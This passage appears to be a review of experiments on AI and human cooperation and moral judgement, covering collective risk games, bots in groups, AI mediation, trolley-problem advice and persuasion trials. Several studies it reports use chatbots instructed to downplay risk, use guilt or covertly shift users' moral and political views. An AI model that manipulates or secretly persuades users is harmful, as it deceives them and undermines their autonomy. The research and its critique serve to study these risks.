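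In-group favouritism comes closest to an exception. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported an experiment with 1,224 US adults who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. According to the ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced that belief compared with two control conditions, and participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. Some hostility to other groups evidently rests on false beliefs, and facts can reduce that hostility. The experiment did not test whether people who hold no such beliefs would stop favouring their own group.

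The hiring-style task used by Yang and colleagues is less relevant than it looks. All their participants were of Asian origin, and those in the race task qualified for it by rating white applicants as high earners too often. That is a stereotype about who has money, and it favoured a group none of them belonged to.

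## Experiments on cooperation in groups

Some problems persist even when everyone judges the facts correctly. In a social dilemma, each person is tempted to contribute less than would be best for the group, and everyone is worse off if they all do so. Examples include the prisoner's dilemma and the overgrazed pasture that Savulescu and Persson compare to climate change. Researchers have tried using AI in such situations to advise the players, play alongside them, set the group's rules or connections, or draft statements that opponents might both accept.

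### The collective risk game

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that resembles the problem of preventing a climate disaster. Five players who cannot talk to one another each receive 10 tokens and decide how many to give to a common fund against flooding. If the fund reaches 30 tokens, there is no flood and the players keep whatever they did not give. Otherwise, there is an 80% chance that a flood wipes out everything they kept. They play five rounds, with new tokens each time, and after each round they see the group's total but not who gave what.

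If all five players give 6 tokens, each keeps 4 for certain. If all five give 5, the fund holds only 25, and each player keeps 5 tokens with a probability of 0.2. Holding back one more token each therefore cuts their expected earnings by three-quarters, from 4 tokens to 1.

The difficulty is that no player controls the total. Suppose the other four give *S* tokens between them, where *S* is between 20 and 30. A player who makes up the difference gives 30 − *S* and keeps *S* − 20. A player who gives nothing has a 20% chance of keeping all 10 tokens, which is worth 2 on average. For someone who cares only about money, making up the difference is therefore worthwhile only if

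*S* − 20 > 2, or *S* > 22.

A player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to give. If the others give 24 tokens, the player does best to give 6. If they give 21, or have already given 30, the player does best to give nothing. If all five players expect nothing from one another, they will all give nothing, and no one can reach the target alone because nobody has more than 10 tokens. A group can therefore fail even if no member makes an error that an AI adviser could correct.

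### Cooperative and selfish assistants

Møller and colleagues had 1,283 people play 307 group games and randomly assigned each group to a condition. Players in the control groups chose their contribution once. Everyone else made a first pledge, then read a fixed message or chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. Some assistants were set up to raise contributions and others to lower them.

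Half of the assistants also adapted their arguments to the player. Before the game, participants chose nine times how to divide money with a stranger. One such choice was between $480 each, the cooperative option; $540 for themselves and $280 for the stranger, the individualistic option; and $480 for themselves and $80 for the stranger, the competitive option. Participants were classified by the kind of option they usually picked, and nobody was classified as competitive.

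| Condition | Average contribution (tokens) | Rounds in which the group met the target (of 5) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative assistant, general | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative assistant, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish assistant, general | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish assistant, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

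Groups with a cooperative assistant met the target in about 85% of rounds, compared with 75% in the control groups. With a selfish assistant, the rate fell to 51% for the general version and 41% for the personalised one.

The selfish assistant was instructed to maximise the player's own earnings, but its users earned 21% to 28% less than people without an assistant. Each token kept was worth 5 cents, so a group whose members each gave exactly 6 tokens in every round would have earned $1.00 per person. Groups with the personalised selfish assistant averaged $0.49 per person, slightly less than the $0.50 players could have expected if they had all given nothing.

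The cooperative effect was clear in the first round and then faded, although the assistant kept talking to players in every round and they kept replying about as often. The selfish effect lasted throughout the game. Players in the same game influence one another after the first round, so these comparisons are based on about 50 independent games per condition rather than 200 independent people. The cooperative effect, which amounts to half a round per game, is therefore less certain than the selfish effect, which is more than twice as large.

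### Is selfish persuasion stronger?

Møller and colleagues conclude that AI can undermine cooperation more easily than it can build it. Experiments on individuals have also found larger effects from egoistic advice. In this game, however, the selfish assistant suggested larger changes than the cooperative one. The cooperative assistant typically suggested giving one more token, while the selfish one suggested giving two or three fewer.

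The effects look similar when divided by the size of the request. Average contributions rose by about 0.3 tokens for a suggested change of 1, or 0.3 per token requested. They fell by 0.7 to 0.9 tokens for a suggested change of about 2.5, or 0.27 to 0.36 per token requested. This calculation is rough because it averages over rounds and people may not respond in proportion to the request, but it suggests that much of the difference between the effects came from the larger request.

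The target also made a drop in contributions matter more than an equal rise. The control groups gave 6.30 tokens per person, or 31.5 for a full group, just above the 30 they needed, so a small drop was enough to take an average group below the target. A small rise only added to its margin of safety.

This may also help explain why the cooperative effect faded. Once players have seen the fund reach its target, giving more than necessary looks wasteful. One participant told the assistant that the group had reached 31 when he gave 8, so 7 might still be enough. He was right if nobody else changed their contribution, but if two players had reasoned this way, the total would have been 29, short of the target. The selfish assistant's effect was not limited in this way. It also told some players that others would not sacrifice as they did, and each failed round would have made that easier to believe.

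The assistants also differed in honesty. Møller and colleagues told the selfish one to downplay the risk of disaster, and gave it the line "80% is just a probability" to use on individualistic players. They did not tell the cooperative assistant to exaggerate the risk. A fairer test would forbid both assistants from misleading people and have them request equal changes, from a starting point where a rise and a fall matter equally. The result is still a useful warning, because someone trying to break up a group's cooperation would have no reason to ask for only one token or to be honest about the risk.

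The cooperative assistant was instructed to "subtly influence" players and to encourage them to reconsider without saying explicitly that they could still change their pledge, so its advice was not fully open either. With cooperative players, the personalised version was also supposed to use "subtle guilt about disappointing the team", which would be manipulation under some of the definitions discussed earlier.

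Appealing to guilt seems to have achieved little, since the general version, which had no instruction to use it, did at least as well. Among players with a cooperative profile, only the selfish assistants changed contributions relative to the control group. Personalised cooperative persuasion had its clearest success with individualistic players, who gave significantly more when the assistant presented a contribution as insurance against losing their own money. That argument is correct when the others have given between 22 and 30 tokens, and the player could check it.

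### Advice that did not improve cooperation

Møller and colleagues cite five papers to support the view that AI has little or no effect on cooperation in such games. They suspect that many earlier assistants failed because they informed players about the game without trying to persuade them. The title of one of the five, a working paper by Qiao, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2026), suggests a different explanation: *Norms in Conflict: Why AI Advisors Fail to Improve Human Coordination*.

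An abstract by Tim Cason in the Economic Science Association's *Final Program* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment. Groups of four choose how much to put towards a project, which goes ahead only if the total reaches a threshold. The project is worth a different amount to each member. If the total is too low, everyone gets their money back, in some versions with a bonus. Some players can consult OpenAI's GPT-5, and in a separate comparison the AI makes all the decisions. According to the preliminary results, AI players coordinated better because their decisions did not depend on how much they earned relative to others.

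An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a project costs 40 and is worth 5, 15, 25 and 35 to the four members. There are at least three ways to divide the cost that someone could call fair:

| Rule | Payments | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the same | 10, 10, 10, 10 | −5, 5, 15, 25 |
| Everyone pays half of what the project is worth to them | 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5 | 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5 |
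| Everyone gains the same | −5, 5, 15, 25 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |

Under the first rule, one member loses money, and under the third, the others have to pay that member to take part. A player interested only in their own earnings would accept the second rule, since it leaves everybody better off than having no project. A player who thinks that costs or gains should be equal might refuse, and an adviser could not change that by recalculating the numbers. In the same programme, Yuwen Zhou describes an experiment on a repeated game in which players can take turns to pay, which is fair, or leave it to whoever has the lowest cost, which is efficient. An AI adviser that recommends either option is making a moral judgement.

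Advice may also work by changing what people expect of one another. In *AI Advice and Cooperation*, Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024) had people chat with ChatGPT for up to four minutes, then play a single prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. Players earned 5 each if both cooperated and 2 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1. The researchers instructed the chatbot to favour either cooperation or defection. Its advice changed both what people chose and what they expected the other player to do, even in an "aware" condition where the researchers had predicted no effect.

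The chatbot knew nothing about the stranger, so it had no evidence for changing those beliefs. If both players consult the same cooperative adviser, their new optimism may be justified. If only one does, that player is more likely to end up with 1. The adviser's effect on a group therefore depends on how many members use it, which an experiment on isolated individuals cannot measure.

AI can also improve people's results while making them less considerate of one another. *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado, 2025) reports an experiment in which 120 pairs steered robot cars or virtual ones in a game of chicken. In this game, a driver does best by holding course while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. Using real cars and giving drivers automatic steering help both improved performance, but realism did so by encouraging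 reciprocity, while the AI help did so by encouraging self-centred driving.

### Bots as members of the group

An AI system can also take part in the game. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published the best-known early experiment of this kind, *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*. Groups of 20 had to choose colours so that no two neighbours in a network had the same one, and each player could see only their own neighbours. In some groups, three of the 20 were simple bots. When the bots were at the centre of the network and chose colours at random 10% of the time, the groups' median time to a solution fell by more than half.

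Such groups often get stuck in an arrangement that no single player can improve, although a better one exists. An occasional random move gets them unstuck and makes other players try something new. But everyone in that game wanted the same outcome. In a social dilemma, people gain by leaving others to contribute, and a bot's random moves do not remove that incentive.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested bots in a public goods game, where the conflict of interest is sharper than in the collective risk game. Four players receive 100 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiply the total by 1.5 and divide it equally, so a player gets back 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 of a token for each token they contribute. Each player therefore earns more by keeping their tokens, whatever the others do. Yet if everyone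 contributes everything, each player ends up with 150 tokens, compared with 100 if no one contributes.

Each group had three people and a bot, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. The bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The 236 participants in the final sample played ten rounds and saw only the group's total contribution.

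Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that people would cooperate less with a player labelled as AI, but they detected no difference. Their data make it unlikely that the label changed contributions by more than 5 tokens out of 100. The bot's strategy also made little difference. People mostly followed what the whole group had given in the previous round and what they themselves had given before, and contributions slowly declined.

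A single generous bot is therefore not enough to set an example, at least when nobody can see which player is being generous. This finding is less certain than the one about labels because the sample was small. With three people to a group, the 236 participants made about 79 groups, or roughly 26 for each strategy, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Labels matter more when players can see which individuals are labelled as AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen presented some of them to their opponents as AI. In mixed groups, these players earned about 18% less per round than those presented as human (£0.725 compared with £0.879). They took part in slightly fewer final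 agreements (83.5% compared with 88.2%), but most of the gap in earnings came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. The gap hardly changed over ten rounds.

Players did not know how they were labelled to others. Those labelled as AI presumably saw themselves as human, and they also made lower opening offers to opponents labelled as AI (an average of 2.6 points, compared with 3.2 for opponents labelled as human). This could be explained by in-group favouritism towards humans, or by a belief that machines accept low offers or have no use for money. The explanation about money seems weaker, because the gap was almost the same when players were told that the AI was bargaining on behalf of a person. Someone who sends an AI delegate to negotiate might therefore do worse because of how other people react to it, even if it bargains as well as they would.

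People may change how they treat a machine in response to its behaviour. *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024) examines the "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. Pairs exchanged messages before a single prisoner's dilemma, and the penalty disappeared with language models that acted fairly, but not with selfish or altruistic ones. Yuhao Fu reports a related result in the Economic Science Association's programme. Proposers in a bargaining game at first offered ChatGPT about as much as they offered people, then raised their offers in later rounds because it rejected more of them. A fair machine that also rejects low offers may do more for cooperation than one that always gives. Designers could also avoid the penalty by passing the bot off as human, but it would then be influencing people who had not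 agreed to that.

### Rules and connections chosen by AI

A different approach is to change the game so that cooperation pays better. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) gave four players unequal amounts of money, which they could keep or invest in a fund that grew. The question was how to divide the proceeds. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, while shares based on the amount invested favour those who started with more.

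The researchers trained an AI system on simulated players to find the rule that would win the most votes. It learned to reward people roughly according to the share of their own money they had invested. Under such a rule, someone who has 4 coins and invests all of them receives more than someone who has 10 and invests 5. Real players then tried this rule and rules designed by humans, and a majority voted for the AI's.

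This design leaves the final judgement to the people affected, who vote on a rule after playing under it. But a rule can win the vote without being fair. If one rich player faces three poorer ones, a rule that takes too much from the rich player could still win by three votes to one. The researchers made a moral choice when they asked the AI to maximise votes.

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) changed who interacted with whom while keeping the payoffs the same. Groups of 16 people played a cooperation game on a network, and an AI "social planner" recommended links to create or break. At the end of the game, 77.7% of choices were cooperative, compared with 42.8% in networks that never changed. The planner tended to place uncooperative players in small neighbourhoods of people who cooperated, whereas earlier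 methods had cut them off from the others.

This result makes sense because people in these games respond strongly to what those around them do. An uncooperative player whose few neighbours all cooperate has good evidence that cooperation is normal. The planner supplied that evidence by arranging real experiences, whereas the selfish assistant in the collective risk game tried to create distrust with words. The arrangement could still resemble the hiring firm's silent reordering of its list if players did not know the planner's aim. An organisation using such a planner could tell everyone the planner's purpose without giving up the mechanism, because players would still have cooperative neighbours.

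A higher rate of cooperation can also harm people outside the group, as when companies agree to keep prices high. The games measure only the players' earnings, so training a planner or adviser on them would not reward it for considering anyone else. If it strengthened ties within one group in ways that harmed another, it could make in-group favouritism worse while its measured results improved.

### Drafting common ground between opponents

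All of these games give the players a shared measure of success in points or money. People who disagree about immigration or the voting age have no such measure, and they may first need to find out what they agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system for this purpose and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups in several steps:

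1. Each person privately writes down an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks a winner as if they had voted.
4. The participants criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their comments to write new versions.
5. They choose between the results.

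More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The revised statements gave weight to minority objections while reflecting the majority's view.

A 56% preference is a modest advantage, but a machine can serve thousands of groups at once, which human mediators cannot. The participants also had more control than the players in the collective risk game, because they wrote the opinions, criticised the draft and could reject the outcome. But their control was incomplete, because they chose among statements the machine had written. A draft can make one side's concern its main point and reduce the other's to a qualifying clause, and a group pleased to have agreed may not notice.

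People can also agree on a statement without giving anything up. Five people might endorse the sentence "everyone should do their fair share to prevent flooding" and then give 4 tokens each, especially if they disagree about what a fair share is. Møller and colleagues' game could test whether mediation changes what people do. Before the first round, some groups could draft a contribution rule with the machine's help and others could draft one unaided, and researchers could then compare their contributions. A third set of groups could discuss an unrelated topic, to show how much of any benefit came simply from talking.

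AI can give more limited help by suggesting how to phrase a disagreement without changing its content. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people with opposing views on gun control for an online conversation. In some pairs, before a participant sent a message, a language model suggested more polite or more understanding ways to phrase it, which the participant could ignore. The suggestions improved the tone and reported quality of the conversations and made people more willing to respect the other side's right to its view, but did not systematically change participants' positions on gun control.

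## Experiments on changing people's moral views

Researchers have tried to change people's moral views in some experiments, and most of these attempts have worked, at least for a while. Few of the questions they used have an agreed answer, so they can measure how much people's views changed but can rarely tell whether those views improved.

### Advice on the trolley problem

The first experiments with chatbots used the trolley cases. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, questioned ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release. They asked in several wordings whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers before asking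 them to judge the switch or footbridge case. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

People's judgements followed whichever answer they had read. A follow-up paper, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gives the percentages for the footbridge dilemma. Among people who read ChatGPT's case for pushing the man, 63% thought it right to push him, compared with 25% among those who read its case against. When the same texts were labelled as the moral adviser's, the figures were 72% and 17%.

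Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made alone still depended on which answer they had read, so they could not discount the advice. Fewer participants, 67%, thought that others would have judged the same way without advice.

Krügel and colleagues analysed responses only from the 767 people who could later identify both their adviser and its advice. They had preregistered this rule, but people who found the advice persuasive may have been more likely to remember it, so the effect on less attentive readers could be smaller.

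According to the follow-up paper, ChatGPT has since come to recognise the trolley problem and stopped taking a side. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Consistency is normally a virtue in an adviser, but a consistent chatbot's influence accumulates because it pushes everyone the same way, whereas ChatGPT in 2022 pushed some users one way and some the other.

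### Advice with and without reasons

People might follow a chatbot's advice because of the arguments it gives. Krügel and colleagues tested this in May 2023 by removing the argument from some of ChatGPT's answers and leaving only the recommendation. All 1,269 people in the analysis judged the footbridge case, and the table shows how many thought it right to push the man.

| Named source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
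|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

Recommendations without reasons worked about as well as those with reasons, whoever gave them. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant to decide, and that any advice offers an easy way out. *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, says more cautiously that advice "might" do this.

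They also think that people invent a justification after following advice. Among those who followed the reasoned advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than people who thought it came from a moral adviser (4.31 versus 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6), although the text was the same. On this account, people who could not appeal to the source's authority gave more credit to its argument. But people may have expected less of a chatbot in 2023, and so been more impressed by a passable argument from one.

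### Everyday dilemmas

In their 2026 paper, Landes and colleagues used moral problems more familiar than whether to push a man off a footbridge, a choice hardly anyone will ever face. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for keeping the promise, which the researchers called altruistic, and four for taking the higher price, which they called egoistic. Participants rated what the person should do on a scale from −50 (egoistic) to 50 (altruistic).

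In the first study, 189 people judged six dilemmas. Those who read egoistic advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more egoistic than those who read altruistic advice did. It did not matter whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields", supposedly a philosopher with a doctorate, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The second study let people form their own opinion of the adviser. The 490 participants first judged a dilemma, then consulted a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems. They then read its advice on the original dilemma and judged that dilemma again. For half of them, AdviceAI had secret instructions to give useless advice on these other problems. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants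 rated the useless version's advice at −33 on average, compared with 38 for the useful version. Yet the final advice, which was the same for both groups, changed their judgements about equally.

Egoistic advice had more effect than altruistic advice. Answers changed by an average of 22.2 points after egoistic advice and 14.8 after altruistic advice. These averages count changes in either direction, so they include people who moved away from the advice or whose answers varied for unrelated reasons. The paper's main statistical model implies a net movement of about 18 points towards the egoistic advice and 9 towards the altruistic advice.

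Selfish assistants also had the larger effect in the collective risk game. This may be because people had more room to move in that direction, which is a simpler explanation than selfish advice being inherently more persuasive. In the third study, the average first answer was about 25, which left 25 points of the scale above it and 75 below. Landes and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They had also picked the two dilemmas on which advice had worked best in the first study, so both effects are probably larger than usual.

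The third study tested reasons. All 663 participants consulted the useful version of AdviceAI and then received egoistic advice in one of three forms:

- the original advice, with sensible reasons
- a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the problem
- a recommendation with absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200

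The bare recommendation moved answers 6.9 points towards egoism. The averages in the paper imply that sensible reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a *d* of 0.25, or 8 to 9 points on this scale, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from sensible reasons. Absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points away from egoism. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. No group judged the dilemma twice without advice, so part of the movement could have come from being asked again.

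Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept a recommendation if it "seems good enough", rejecting it only when something about it is plainly wrong. This would be an odd kind of moral deference, since people would be judging only the adviser's latest answer and ignoring the adviser's record.

Another explanation is that people who read the bare recommendation could easily have supplied the missing reason themselves. The reason for taking the higher price is obvious, and the "neutral" restatement mentioned the $300 again. People judging the footbridge case can likewise work out that five is more than one. Both experiments show that spelling out an argument adds little when people can think of it themselves. A better test would use a problem in which most people overlook the decisive consideration.

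Either way, giving reasons with a verdict does not ensure that users will weigh them. This gives some support to Lara's preference for a Socratic assistant, which offers no verdict, though none of these studies tested such an assistant.

### Chatbots that follow a moral theory

A chatbot might change the principles people apply to many cases, rather than give advice on one. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules and duties, and the other from consequences for overall welfare.

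They measured people's principles using process dissociation, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. Someone who refuses to break a man's arm to stop him from killing several people may care strongly about the rule against harm, or may care little about saving lives. A single answer can't distinguish these two motives, so the method uses two kinds of dilemma. In ten dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than damage. In the other ten, a similar act, such as breaking the man's arm to stop him from painting graffiti, does too little good to justify the harm.

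Let *I* be the share of acts a person rejects in the first ten dilemmas, where rules and outcomes conflict, and let *C* be the share they reject in the other ten, where both count against the act. The method assumes that outcomes settle a person's answer with probability *U*. When they don't, the rule against harm leads the person to reject the act with probability *D*, and otherwise the person accepts it. This gives

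*C* = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

*I* = (1 − *U*) × *D*

and therefore

*U* = *C* − *I*

*D* = *I* / (1 − *U*).

Suppose Anna and Ben both reject five of the ten beneficial acts, so they would get the same score on an ordinary count. Anna also rejects nine of the ten pointless ones, so her *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and her *D* is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Ben rejects only five of the pointless ones, so his *U* is 0 and his *D* is 0.5. Anna cares about both rules and outcomes, while Ben may be answering at random.

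The two scores are not fully independent. If Anna is persuaded to reject two more beneficial acts and changes nothing else, her *U* falls to 0.2 while her *D* rises to 0.875.

In the first study, 124 people judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with one of the chatbots and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more. Right after the discussions, people who had used the rule-based chatbot scored higher on *D* (*d* = 0.90) and lower on *U* (*d* = 0.98) than people who had used the outcome-based one. Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, respectively.

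The differences had shrunk by about two-fifths and a quarter, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight and say that participants had internalised the arguments. More importantly, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions. A lasting change of principle should also appear in their judgements of dilemmas they had not discussed with the chatbot.

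The second study tested for effects beyond the dilemmas. It had 274 American participants, including a control group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who used the rule-based chatbot scored higher on *D* (*d* = 0.77) and lower on *U* (*d* = −0.75), while the outcome-based chatbot raised *U* (*d* = 0.67) and left *D* about the same. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with 11 proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists, and how likely they would be to vote for them.

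Lyu and colleagues used mediation analysis on the ratings, which multiplies two estimates. The rule-based chatbot raised the standardised score for *D* by 0.63 relative to the control group. The results imply that people who scored one unit higher on *D* agreed about 0.83 points less with a proposal for free choice on abortion. Multiplying the two gives the reported indirect effect of −0.52. In similar calculations, the rule-based chatbot reduced agreement with 10 of the 11 proposals and willingness to vote for all 11. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any of them.

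The second of these estimates is a correlation. For example, religion may lead some people both to score high on *D* and to oppose abortion, but a chatbot that raised someone's score would not convert them to that religion. Comparing the groups' policy ratings directly would be a stronger test.

The rule-based chatbot's estimated effect was to lower support for proposals with little in common politically, such as a ban on private guns and government surveillance. All of the proposals would have introduced new policies. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern from omission bias, since voting for a new policy means taking part in whatever harm it does, while leaving things alone feels safer. If they are right, an adviser that emphasises duties could strengthen one of the evolved biases that AI was supposed to correct. Presenting half of the policies as existing laws that the government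 might repeal would help test this explanation.

### Covert pushes

Participants in the Lyu experiments could see that their chatbot kept returning to the same kind of argument. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot instructed to hide its aim. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each case, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. For four cases, the chatbot discussed the case and had instructions to "subtly influence" the rating without revealing the direction. For the other four, a different chatbot discussed a harmless subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

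The chatbot argued for leniency if the user's first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side if it was exactly 5. It therefore usually opposed the user's view, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would have supported it.

| Condition | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
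| Push towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both pushes appear to have worked, with lasting effects. But extreme scores tend to move towards the average even without an intervention, and this regression to the mean shifts ratings in the same direction as the chatbot did. Someone who would normally give a case a 6 may give it a 7.5 in a severe mood and return to 6 two weeks later. The same problem affected the fairness training by Yang and colleagues.

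Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the control cases by their first rating. Neither the high nor the low ratings had changed significantly immediately after the harmless conversation, so regression does not explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the persuaded and control ratings had narrowed, as one would expect if part of the effect had worn off. The right comparison is between the total change, from first rating to last, in persuaded cases and in control cases that began equally high.

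The paper's overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. In persuaded cases it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, while in control cases it counts only increases as positive. Regression to the mean therefore raises the score in persuaded cases but partly cancels out in control cases.

The effect sizes are also hard to interpret. The abstract gives a *d* of 0.735 to 1.576 for the immediate changes, but dividing the changes in the table by the spread of the ratings gives about 0.6 for leniency and 0.95 for strictness. The paper reports a much smaller immediate effect for the overall measure, *d* = 0.181, although the accompanying test statistic implies about 0.5. According to the abstract, the effects grew over the two weeks, but neither change between the second and third ratings was statistically significant.

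Even the immediate effect may not be due to covert persuasion. The control conversations were about something else, so we cannot tell whether the effect came from the chatbot's persuasion or from five minutes of thinking about the case. Reflection alone could make an extreme rating more moderate. Randomly choosing the direction of persuasion for every case, and adding a balanced discussion of the same cases for comparison, would have addressed both problems.

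The claim that participants were unaware of the influence has little support. They rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, but someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader. Teng and colleagues do not report asking participants whether either chatbot had tried to change their minds.

### Debate champions and donations

Larger trials have mostly tested political opinions, but one also measured whether people gave to charity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, and a control group chatted about a non-political topic.

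The human experts had considerable advantages. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

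The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. The accuracy of the claims made little difference, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

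In the last experiment, 18 professional fundraisers competed with an AI system to raise money for Save the Children. The AI had instructions to explain what each donation would achieve. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can change moral conduct as well as survey ratings, though the sums were small and text chat may not suit fundraisers who usually speak to donors.

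When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no effect on a new decision about donating after four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

All of these participants had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave it to registered voters to use for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

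In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

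The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, these correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero, but the effect on the full three-question scale was just large enough.

Hidden persuasion also had a downside for the provider. People exposed to it were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

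### Why the effects differ so much

Lack of exposure explains part of the tenfold gap, based on figures from Velez and colleagues. Universal basic income rarely came up, and four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned. Among people who received the chatbot's argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the effect in the whole group. The effect of the open conversation was still about five times as large.

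Timing may explain more of the gap. Participants reported their views immediately after the open conversation, but a hidden argument could have come weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14. This analysis was unplanned and selects people by what they did during the experiment, so it is only suggestive. The rest of the gap could reflect how much the chatbot said. Its hidden remarks about basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words of argument in the open conversation.

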